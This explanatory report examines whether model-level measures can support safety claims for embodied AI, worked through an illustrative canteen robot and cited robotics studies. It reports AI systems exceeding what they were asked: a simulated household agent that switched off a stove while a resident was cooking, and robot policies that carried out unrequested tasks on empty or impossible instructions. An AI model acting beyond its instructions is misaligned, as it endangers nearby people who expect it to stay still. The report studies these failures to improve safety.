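# Can model-level safety measures support safety claims for embodied AI, and how is safety re-established after updates?

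## What does it mean to claim that an embodied AI system is safe?

Embodied AI is AI that senses the physical world, acts on it and senses the result, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and humanoid robots. Older industrial robots mostly repeated fixed programs behind fences. Developers now build many robots on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, like those used in chatbots. A person can tell such a robot what to do in ordinary words, and the robot can attempt a task that nobody programmed step by step.

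That flexibility makes it hard to show that the robot is safe, because engineers cannot list in advance everything it will do. Developers try to make the model itself safer by varying its training data, adding examples of safe behaviour, filtering its outputs and testing it more. Engineers in older safety-critical industries start with the whole machine in the place where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this second approach "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety covers concerns that are not tied to a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. It is an open question how far upstream work can support a downstream claim, and whether that support survives the next model update.

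### The parts of a current robot

This report uses the example of an invented kitchen robot that carries cups and hot drinks from the serving counter to the tables of a staffed canteen. It has one arm on a wheeled base, and its makers call this build version 1. All numbers given for it in this report are illustrative.

Its sensors are cameras, a laser scanner near the floor, and gauges that measure the angle of each joint and the weight in the gripper. The camera images go to an embodied reasoning model, a vision-language model that plans the robot's steps. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is Google DeepMind's model card for one such model, a summary of its inputs, uses and limits. It lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output. Given the instruction "take a tea to table four", a reasoning model splits the errand into steps, calls a second model to carry out each one,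 and checks progress through the cameras. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this division of labour in Google DeepMind's own robots, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that many humanoids share the two-model design.

The second model is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a language instruction into robot motions. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and the robot's joint readings as inputs, and "robot actions as numerical values" as outputs. The policy therefore outputs a dangerous motion as a row of numbers that looks much like the numbers for any other motion.

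The low-level controller below the policy is conventional software that converts those numbers into motor commands and regulates speed, force and balance. It must keep to strict timing because braking and force control, unlike planning, cannot tolerate uneven delays. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a numerically correct command may still be unsafe if it arrives too late.

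The protective functions come last, and they limit what the machine can do whatever the models output. A protective function is safety-rated when engineers have built and assessed it to a stated reliability under a recognised safety standard. The obvious example is a stop button, but the same survey notes that stopping is not always safe, such as when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding a hot object. A hard stop would spill version 1's tea, so its stop function slows the base gradually and keeps the cup level.

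### From hazards to a safety claim

For the canteen, harm means injury to people. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as tea at 75 °C or a moving arm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Engineers identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, devise mitigations, and write safety requirements. They then design the system to meet those requirements, verify and validate it, monitor it in use, and document all of this.

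Harm is different from task failure. A robot that leaves the tea on the counter has failed safely. If it delivers the tea by swinging it over a customer's head, a benchmark that measures task completion would count this as a success, even though the robot acted unsafely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore distinguishes safe from unsafe successes and safe from unsafe failures.

A statement of risk has to specify where the risk arises and who faces it. The operating domain is the set of tasks, places, people and conditions that a safety claim covers. A label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it leaves out payloads, tools and how close people come to the machine. Ideally the machine would detect that it had left its domain and stop work, but the National Academies warn that a detector built on machine learning makes errors of its own. Version 1 can't reliably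 recognise a wet floor, so its safety claim depends on an employee checking the floor.

A safety claim states that a named system version, doing named tasks in named conditions, keeps the risk of harm below a stated limit. Version 1's claim reads:

> When kitchen robot version 1 carries cups and hot drinks from the serving counter to the tables of one named canteen during staffed hours, it causes on average fewer than 1 injury needing at least first aid per 100,000 deliveries.

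Each term needs a definition, or the makers could later stretch the claim to cover a different robot.

| Term | Meaning in the version 1 claim (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Version 1 | Reasoning model R1, VLA policy P1, controller software C1, two-finger gripper G1, one arm, wheeled base, fixed camera positions |
| Task | Pick up one ceramic cup, carry it upright, set it on a table; at most 300 ml at 75 °C; no pouring and no handing cups to people |
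| Place | One canteen with a level floor, which staff check is dry, and lighting of at least 300 lux |
| People | Adult customers and staff, with a trained employee in the room |
| Protective functions | A wrist limiter keeps a loaded cup within 10 degrees of upright; the laser scanner slows the base to 0.3 m/s when a person is within 1.5 m; a stop button starts the controlled stop |
| Harm counted | Any scald, blow or cut that needs first aid or more |
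| Limit | Fewer than 1 such injury per 100,000 deliveries, on average |

At 200 deliveries a day and 250 working days a year, the limit comes to one injury every two years. The canteen, its customers and its regulator have to decide whether that is acceptable, since testing can only show whether the robot meets the limit.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a safety claim holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part scheme. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence, and it is the easiest part to leave unwritten.

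Version 1's makers divide their claim into smaller ones, one for each way a person could get hurt. One sub-claim is that tilted cups cause fewer than 1 injury per 400,000 deliveries. Two pieces of evidence support it. In delivery trials, policy P1 commanded a dangerous tilt near a person about once in 500 deliveries (how many trials it takes to trust such a figure is a statistical question of its own). In a separate assessment, the wrist limiter failed to hold the cup level on at most 1 in 1,000 such commands. The argument multiplies them:

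1/500 × 1/1,000 = 1/500,000

If we cautiously assume that every tilt that gets past the limiter injures someone, tilted cups use up a fifth of the total allowance. Collisions, dropped cups and all other causes of injury must fit within the remaining four fifths.

The multiplication is valid only if the limiter's failure rate on deliveries where the policy errs is no higher than the rate found in its own assessment. Suppose the limiter switches on when the gripper's weight gauge registers a load, but a nearly empty cup is too light to register. If such a cup is also unlike those in P1's training data, the limiter would be off during the deliveries where the policy is most likely to tilt the cup. Both test reports would be accurate, but the conclusion would be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against combining evidence without checking for such common causes.

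Safety cases come from industries where they were easier to support. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power design to a precise specification, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and a validated justification largely holds until the next design change. AI developers, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no settled right answer to test against, so they compare the model with an existing system. The owner of the finished product may also depend on another company's model, which that company can change without notice. If the canteen's robot accesses R1 over the internet, the provider could replace the "version 1" in the claim without anyone at the canteen doing anything.

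### Measures on the model and measures on the machine

A model-level measure acts on a model's training, outputs or test scores. Developers of embodied AI rely on four such measures. They train on more varied data so that fewer situations are unfamiliar to the model. They add safety examples that show when a robot should refuse, slow down or ask. They filter outputs with a component that blocks or changes a proposed plan or motion before the robot carries it out. They also run extra evaluation, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

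A system-level measure acts on parts of the machine other than the model, or on its setting, such as a force limit, an independent stop, a restricted area or a lid on the cup. Output filtering is a borderline case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* classifies a mechanism that only filters model outputs as model-level, and reserves the system level for independent enforcement while the machine is moving.

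The same safety behaviour can come from a model or from a separate device. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. Version 1's scanner does a similar job in the canteen, but it measures distance and works without either model, while the humanoid's halt depends on a model recognising a person in an image and issuing the right call. Google DeepMind does not offer the model as a substitute for such a device. In the model card, it tells users not to use the model in safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Terms of use tend to be broad, so this restriction may reflect legal caution as much as engineering judgement. In the more specific card for the On-Device policy, Google DeepMind recommends an embodied reasoning model for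 judgements about meaning, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

That advice is closer to robotics practice than to chatbot development. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), work on foundation models mostly treats safety as something to train into a model or correct afterwards, while builders of autonomous robots rarely assume that a learned policy will always behave correctly.

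### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. Their leading example is the phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious web page. The email's text is ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked page. Because the attacker chooses what to show the model and never shows it that page, the model lacks the information to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. It could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The main defences therefore have to be elsewhere, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

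The essay accepts that acting on the model makes sense when an output is wrong however it is used, such as sexual imagery of children or memorised copyrighted text. It does not call alignment or red-teaming useless. It is mainly about misuse, and says its argument should also apply to other failures, including accidents, "though less strongly". A scald caused by the kitchen robot in a canteen would be an accident, so the argument applies less strongly to it.

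*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), from a group centred on the University of Pennsylvania, calls for robot safeguards that take account of context. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the paper's senior author, George Pappas, gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Barez, another co-author, adds in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same in both cases.

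Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies unchanged to embodied AI. Motion commands alone don't show whether a pour is harmless or will scald someone, just as innocuous text alone doesn't show whether an email is phishing. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes "action safety", which requires a motion to be feasible and within physical limits, from "decision safety", which requires it to be appropriate in context. The pour onto a hand can satisfy action safety and still violate decision safety.

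The claim that the model lacks the context applies less well to robots. A phisher hides the web page from the model, whereas a robot's camera may plainly show the hand. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, a system in which a vision-language model writes safety rules from what the robot sees as it works. The paper compares CORE with a version whose rules a language model wrote before deployment, without seeing the place, and with a filter that only avoids obstacles. Because engineers can at least try to give a robot the missing context, safe pouring looks more like a model property than safe emailing does.

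Safety is still not a property of the model when the model controls a robot. If the robot is pouring water from a kettle, the kettle may block the camera's view of a person's hand, or the hand may arrive half a second after the arm has begun to tilt. Whether the water misses the hand then depends on where the camera sits, how long a command takes to reach the motors and how fast the wrist can reverse. A test of the model alone covers none of these factors. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds for the robot, but for a different reason. Even if the model has the context and judges it well, the outcome depends partly on the machine and the people around it.

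*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some safety interventions belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Cullen is right about interventions, and this is compatible with the point above. Better training might cut P1's dangerous tilts from 1 in 500 deliveries to 1 in 5,000, which would be well worth doing. But the canteen would still need to find out what happens during the remaining dangerous tilts. *Modular Safety Guardrails* argues that if all the safety is inside the model, there is no boundary between decision and motion that the model cannot bypass, and so nothing to catch those cases.

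The Penn group itself proposes measures at different levels: explicit rules in the model's instructions, training data that includes safety information, and checkpoints at several stages of the robot. Barez also asks for layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The hot cup problem also applies to the brake, so it would need a version for each kind of load.

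Version 1's makers avoid most of the difficulty by leaving pouring out of the safety claim. A robot that only carries cups has no reason to tilt a full one, so the wrist limiter can keep the cup upright without recognising mugs or hands. If the canteen manager later asks for pouring, that limit would have to be removed. The safety case would then depend on the robot telling a mug from a hand every time, even when steam obscures its view.

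### Evidence that outlasts a change

Evidence is durable if it still supports the claim after the model, the machine or the setting changes. By default, we should assume that it does not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* holds that evidence established for one body, set of tasks or configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change".

In the tilted-cup example, suppose the makers replace P1 with a policy P2 that completes more deliveries but commands a dangerous tilt once in 50 instead of once in 500. With the same limiter, the injury rate from tilting rises to 1 in 50,000, twice the allowance for all causes. The assessment of the limiter can still hold if P2's commands are of the kind the assessors tested, but the delivery trials with P1 are not evidence about P2.

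Now suppose the makers keep P1 and fit a new gripper. The limiter's weight gauge is in the gripper, so the limiter's assessment no longer applies, even though the limiter is a system-level measure. P1's trials no longer apply either, because the same commands now move a different hand. Getting the robot to work again may be quick. Parada reports that the On-Device policy adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Those examples teach the policy the motion, but they don't assess the limiter. Similarly, because Google DeepMind evaluated the policy mainly on standing two-armed robots, the model card excludes the risks of mobile platforms from its scope. Those results therefore could not be used to show that a robot on wheels like version 1 drives safely.

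The makers could also make the argument depend less on the policy. They could set aside the trial results and assume that the policy commands a dangerous tilt on every delivery. To keep tilting injuries at 1 in 500,000 deliveries, the limiter could then fail on no more than 1 in 500,000 of these commands, whereas the present one may fail on 1 in 1,000. The makers would need a limiter 500 times as reliable, and evidence that it is. This part of the safety case would then hold for any later policy that commanded at most one dangerous tilt per delivery, though a new gripper would still invalidate it.

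## Does more varied training data make a robot safe in unfamiliar conditions?

A limiter 500 times as reliable might cost more than the rest of the robot, so Version 1's makers would also like policy P1 to command fewer dangerous tilts. The usual way to improve a policy is to train it on more varied examples.

Most VLA policies learn by behaviour cloning. A person performs the task many times, steering the robot remotely or using a hand-held copy of its gripper. A computer records the camera images and the person's motions, and training then adjusts the model to predict those motions from the images and the instruction. Developers vary the data by recording in more rooms, with more objects, under different lighting or on different robots.

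### Why small errors grow

Standard machine learning assumes that a model in use meets the same mix of cases as in training. A cloned policy undermines that assumption as soon as it moves. If P1 holds a cup slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the cup there. The people who recorded the demonstrations rarely let that happen, so P1 has few examples of what to do from that position. Its next motion is therefore more likely to be wrong, which takes the cup further from anything in the data.

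Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on this compounding. They divide a task into T steps and give each step a cost between 0 and 1. The policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reached. Its expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most:

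T²ε

The squared term arises because one error can ruin every step after it. The first error can occur at any of the task's T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it spoils at most T steps. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks a cloned policy's total error does grow with the square of the task's length.

The paper's remedy is DAgger, a method of interactive correction. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. What matters now is the error rate ε in situations that the policy itself reaches. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the excess is at most:

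uTε

DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, up to an added constant, if the developers run enough rounds of correction and the training loss has a suitable mathematical shape. The value of ε depends on how well the best policy the model can represent fits the collected labels.

For a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps, the quadratic bound allows the equivalent of 1 fully bad step in a 100-step delivery and 4 in a 200-step delivery. If an expert could repair any error with the equivalent of 5 fully bad steps, the linear bound would allow the equivalent of 0.05 fully bad steps in the shorter delivery and 0.1 in the longer one.

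This reasoning is harder to apply to a robot carrying tea because the value of u depends on the error. It is small when P1 sets a cup down too near the table's edge, since an expert can push the cup back, but not when P1 spills the tea, which no expert can put back in the cup. Ross and colleagues note that u can grow with T in the worst case, and that the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one. Both bounds also cap the cost of any step at 1, so a scald may count no more than a clumsy grip. The bounds help explain why cloned policies drift, but they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

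Developers can also teach recovery through reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises a task and is rewarded for success. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with further training to imitate demonstrations on a simulated pick-and-place task. Reinforcement learning did much better in tests such as starting the robot in a new pose or moving the object midway through an attempt. It did moderately better with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and about the same with unfamiliar tables and textures. This is good evidence that practice can teach corrections that demonstrations lack. However, rewarding a robot for completing a task, such as delivering a cup, does not by itself penalise unsafe behaviour along the way, such as nearly hitting a customer.

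### Robots in homes they were not trained in

Varied data helps robots in new places. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a VLA policy of the same name on two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and laundry in baskets, and the paper reports consistent success. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots working in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as different robots and images from the web.

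The same team then varied the number of homes and other locations in the training data from 3 to 104. Each version of the policy trained on the same number of unique samples, so only their variety changed. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version whose training data included the test homes.

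This is a strong result for completing chores, but the scores did not separate safe successes from unsafe ones, because they roughly measured the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The policy sent target positions to simple controllers, which had no collision detection to check whether the arm was about to hit anything. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), treats robustness (maintaining performance when conditions change) and safety as separate things to measure, and the home experiments measured only robustness.

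The rate of improvement also matters, because a safety claim usually needs a very low failure rate. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a study that collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The study trained separate policies for tasks such as pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, using data from up to 32 environments, and tested them in 8 new ones. The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of training environments removed a similar fraction of the remaining gap. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 32 environments, each paired with a different object, the policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new environments with new objects.

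The researchers predict from their fitted curve that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment–object pairs to reach a score of 0.99 out of 1. They have not tested this prediction. They fitted each curve to only six points and did not allow for a level at which more data stops helping. Even if the curve holds, rough arithmetic from the reported scores suggests that reaching 0.9999 would take millions of pairs.

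Two newer results show different rates of improvement, but they do not conflict because the studies varied different things. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) varied the amount of pre-training data. Average success on four tasks in unseen environments rose from 26% without pre-training on robot actions to 75% with the full pre-training data. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulation study, varied the number of training scenes. Going from 5 to 25 training kitchens raised success in new kitchens from 29.6% to 39.6%, but going from 25 to 2,500 raised it only to 44.7%.

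An agent with a clean safety record in one home can still act unsafely in another. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes a simulated household in which an agent driven by Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, controls a robot and connected appliances. The researchers tested the agent on 174 combinations of home and task in ten further homes. It passed 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results on the same tasks in the main house. It had made no prohibited interventions in the main run, but made them in 15 episodes in the new homes. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran the relevant task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. The experiment tested a planning model rather than a cloned policy, and it did not vary training data.

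### What happens when the camera moves

Homes differ in many ways at once, so when a robot fails in a new home, the failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Perturbation tests change one thing at a time. Several start from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many policies score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's standard test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

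*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, object layout, lighting, background, sensor noise and the wording of instructions. When the external camera moved, the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.3% to 16.8% in a version that used only that camera, and from 97.1% to 59.7% in a version that also had a camera on the robot's wrist. Some of the camera changes were small, such as a turn of 2 to 10 degrees, while others moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance. Changing the background hardly affected either version.

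The same researchers then trained a related version of the policy on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from varied scenes. This is the LIBERO work's most direct test of whether more varied training data makes a robot safe in unfamiliar conditions, and the benefit was uneven.

| Condition changed | Success before varied training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
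| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven conditions, overall | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Varied data nearly solved the problem of changed cameras, but most of the problem with changed starting poses remained. A different policy design may help more with starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its motions relative to a local frame chosen from the camera images, instead of a fixed frame. It succeeded in 66.0% of tests with changed starting poses, although it succeeded in only 69.7% of tests with changed cameras.

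LIBERO-PRO produced the most extreme results. Zhou and colleagues tested three policies that all scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but success often dropped to 0% when they moved the objects or slightly altered the task. π0.5, the policy that had worked in unfamiliar homes, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two policies scored zero. How the policies behaved is more worrying than their scores. When the researchers removed the object to be picked up, a policy still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it carried out nearly the same motion as before.

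Older policies had similar trouble. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on 20 simulated tasks with 14 kinds of change. Success fell by 30% to 50% under single changes and by more than 75% when several were combined. The researchers repeated some tests on a real robot arm and found a moderate correlation with the simulated results (R² of 0.614), which is some reason to take such simulations seriously.

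The gap has since narrowed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports success rates for a newer policy of 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, for which it had no extra training. Current policies do not necessarily fail when a camera moves, but this one still failed about a fifth of the altered tasks.

### Shortcuts, and why reweighting does not remove them

Zhou and colleagues attribute the grasping at air to shortcut learning. A policy learns a shortcut when it bases its motions on a feature, such as an object's usual position, that predicts the right action in the training data but not in general.

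Suppose that in every demonstration for P1, the tray of cups stands at the left end of the serving counter. "Reach for a cup" and "reach for the left end of the counter" then fit the data equally well. If an employee later puts the tray at the right end and rests a hand at the left end, a policy that has learned to reach for the left end would reach for the hand.

Recording demonstrations with the tray in many positions breaks this coincidence, which is a large part of why varied data helps. But varied data breaks a coincidence only if someone thought to vary the condition involved, or if it happened to vary on its own. If the demonstrators always wore blue gloves while loading the tray, P1 could still learn to wait for blue gloves.

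Makers who can't record more data may try to reweight what they have, so that rare examples count for more. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on each recorded example, and reweighting changes the weights without adding examples. If the tray stands on the left in every recording, the shortcut fits the reweighted data just as well. If no recording shows a customer reaching across the robot's path, there is no such example to give more weight. If 3 recordings in 10,000 show it, multiplying their weight by a thousand makes P1 copy those three responses closely, but it may still respond badly to a customer who reaches from the other side.

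Examples of recovery from error are especially easy to lose from training data. For the final stage of training π0.5, Black and colleagues kept only successful recordings below a fixed length. This is a sensible quality filter, but it probably discards many recordings in which the robot makes a mistake and slowly corrects it. Reweighting the remaining data cannot replace them. The developers would have to record recoveries deliberately, use expert correction as in DAgger, or let the policy learn by trial and error.

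### How often will something new turn up?

The makers can estimate how often P1 will meet a kind of situation that their records don't contain. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only a count of how many types of situation appear exactly once. If N₁ types appear once in N observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is approximately:

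N₁ / N

Suppose the makers log 10,000 deliveries by version 1 in the canteen and sort them into types by lighting, cup weight, route, and where people stand. If 60 types occurred only once, the estimate is 60/10,000, or 0.6%.

The idea is to treat a delivery picked at random from the log as if it were the next one. It would look new only if no other delivery in the log had the same type, which is true of exactly 60 of the 10,000 deliveries.

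At 200 deliveries a day, version 1 would meet a new type of situation about once a day. The safety claim allows fewer than 1 injury per 100,000 deliveries, and about 600 of those deliveries would involve new types of situation. Even if P1 never hurt anyone in a familiar situation, the claim would hold only if fewer than 1 in 600 new situations ended in an injury. The estimate shows how much the claim depends on P1's behaviour in situations missing from the log, but it gives no reason to believe that P1 meets this limit.

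The estimate depends heavily on what the makers count as a type. If they record only whether a person is nearby, they will soon have seen both types many times, and the estimate will be zero. Recording every position to the millimetre would make every delivery unique and the estimate 100%. The makers should fix the categories before counting and make them finest where the policy is most sensitive. The LIBERO-Plus results suggest using finer categories for camera angles and starting poses than for wallpaper.

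The estimate also assumes that the log and future deliveries are independent draws from the same distribution. A log from quiet afternoons would underrepresent lunchtime conditions, and deliveries within the same lunch hour are too similar to count as independent. A log of human demonstrations would also be misleading because, as Ross and colleagues explain, the policy's own errors lead it into situations that the demonstrators avoided. Another canteen would need its own log and might have hazards that fit none of the categories.

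### What a record of data coverage can support

A coverage record lists the conditions in the operating domain and how many training examples include each one. In version 1's safety case, it can support a sub-claim such as "P1's training data include at least 200 deliveries in each stated lighting range and at each stated cup weight". This is useful because an assessor can check the claim and can expect problems in any condition that has no examples.

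To claim that "P1 behaves safely in these conditions", the makers would also need evidence about its behaviour. Black and colleagues trained one version of their policy directly on data from the test homes, without the data from other sources. It did significantly worse than the full version, even though its training data covered the rooms where they tested it. The data that covers a condition can also include bad examples. If a demonstrator carried tea over a seated customer's shoulder, the record would list that as a delivery with a person nearby, and P1 would learn to copy it.

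Counting how often each condition appears in a data set may not show which combinations are missing. Seven conditions with three levels each give 2,187 combinations, and a data set could include every level many times while omitting most combinations. Fei and colleagues found that changing two conditions at once lowered success more than the separate effects would predict. So even if the data cover dim light and crowded aisles well separately, an assessor can't infer that P1 will cope with a crowded aisle in dim light.

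The record may be most useful for finding gaps in the training data. A count of cups by weight would show the makers that P1 had few examples of nearly empty cups, which are also too light to switch on the wrist limiter. The makers could then collect more examples, test the limiter with nearly empty cups, or add a minimum cup weight to the safety claim.

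## Do safety examples teach a robot when not to act?

Demonstrations also tend to leave out the moments when a robot should do nothing. The person recording one already has a task in mind and stops recording when it is done. A policy that learns only from such recordings has no examples of waiting, refusing or asking for help. Developers try to teach these behaviors through safety fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that can already do the task.

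The most direct method is to add training examples in which the right response is to refuse or hold still. Developers can also train a reasoning model to check its answers against written limits, such as the heaviest load the robot's arm can lift, or use reinforcement learning that reduces the model's reward whenever something unsafe happens.

### Policies that move without an instruction

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) at ETRI, a South Korean research institute, tested whether robot policies hold still when they should. They ran six policies from five model families in LIBERO-Goal, the part of the LIBERO simulation with ten tasks in one kitchen.

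Each policy started from the same 200 states with each of four instructions: the normal one, an empty one, a vague one ("do something") and a meaningless one ("xxx"). The objects' positions and the random numbers used in each run were also the same across instructions, so any change in behaviour came from the instruction. An arm counted as still only if it moved less than 5 cm in 300 steps, touched nothing and completed no task.

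When given an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every one of their 200 episodes. Five often completed a task nobody had requested.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed some task when the instruction was empty |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
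| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA's gripper went to the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes but usually achieved nothing there, so its low figure does not show that it refrained from acting. Each of the other policies completed one or two tasks more often than the rest. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes, and the retrained GR00T turned on the stove in 45. The policies completed roughly as many tasks when given "Do something" or "xxx" as when given the empty instruction.

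The usual benchmark score understates this behaviour because it counts only one designated task per episode. With an empty instruction, the retrained GR00T completed the designated task in 6.5% of episodes, which makes it look nearly inactive, but it completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 63% of them.

Jang and colleagues attribute the problem to behaviour cloning, because the recordings used to train the policy contain no examples of a robot holding still on request. Some developers even delete the parts of a recording where the robot is stationary.

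The instruction still affected which task the two GR00T policies performed, but not whether they acted. Given the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. Given impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red" and "eat the cream cheese", neither policy stayed still in any of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. The two policies share an architecture, so other designs may behave differently.

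The study also tested the policies only in simulation, in a single kitchen, with no hazardous tasks and no measure of harm. It does show that these policies can act without being asked, which matters for safety because people may put their hands near a robot they expect to stay still.

### Three attempts to make the policies wait

The simplest remedy tried was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. None of the six policies stayed still with this addition. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate on requested tasks fell from 75.5% to 1%. The policies appear to have treated the sentence as part of a task description rather than as a condition on whether to move.

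The researchers also built a gate outside the policy. At the first step, the gate obtains two short sequences of motions from the policy, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction. It measures the distance d between them and holds the arm still for the whole episode if:

d ≤ τ

To set the threshold τ, the researchers gave each policy the same instruction repeatedly with different random numbers, and chose τ so that 95% of the distances between the resulting motions fell below it. A distance above τ therefore suggests that the instruction, rather than the policy's own randomness, changed the motion.

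For five of the policies, the gate held the arm still in 96% to 100% of episodes with empty, vague or meaningless instructions, and wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary instructions. It did worse with π0.5, blocking 22% of ordinary instructions and letting through 34% of episodes with the instruction "xxx". The tasks it often blocked included the one that π0.5 performed most often without an instruction. If a policy makes much the same motion with or without an instruction, a gate that relies on the difference will block the instruction even when it is valid.

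Version 1's makers could not use this gate unchanged. Its hold command keeps the arm in place with the gripper open, which is harmless in a simulation where the arm starts empty but would make a robot already holding a cup of tea drop it. The gate also decides only once, at the start. By step 75, the motions for different instructions had become so similar that a gate applied then would also have stopped legitimate tasks.

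The third remedy changed the policy itself. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a GR00T model on 200 demonstrations. Each training sample had a 15% chance that its instruction would be replaced by a blank, a neutral sentence or random letters, and for those samples the correct response was to hold still. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The retrained GR00T in the table is the comparison model, trained the same way but without the replacements.

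When given empty, vague or meaningless instructions, the three resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes and touched nothing in at least 98% of them. With the same inputs, the comparison model completed a task in 60.5% to 63% of its episodes. The hold-still examples did not noticeably reduce success at requested tasks, which was 91.5% to 95%.

The arms did not reliably stay in place, though. Depending on the input, the policy from the first training run stayed still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, compared with 1% to 57% for the second run and 25% to 81% for the third. In almost all the other episodes, the arm drifted at least 5 cm without touching anything.

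Small errors accumulate here, as they do in cloned policies generally. An average drift of 0.17 mm per step in one direction adds up to 5 cm in 300 steps. An error that small would barely affect the training score, so runs with equally good scores could differ in whether the arm stays still. This may explain the variation between seeds, although the researchers did not establish its cause. They conclude that developers must test this kind of restraint separately for each trained model.

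### Why hold-still examples did not teach feasibility

The same fine-tuned policies always failed to stay still when a request involved absent objects, such as "fold the towel on the chair" in a kitchen with neither a towel nor a chair. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the comparison model, so the hold-still examples made no useful difference.

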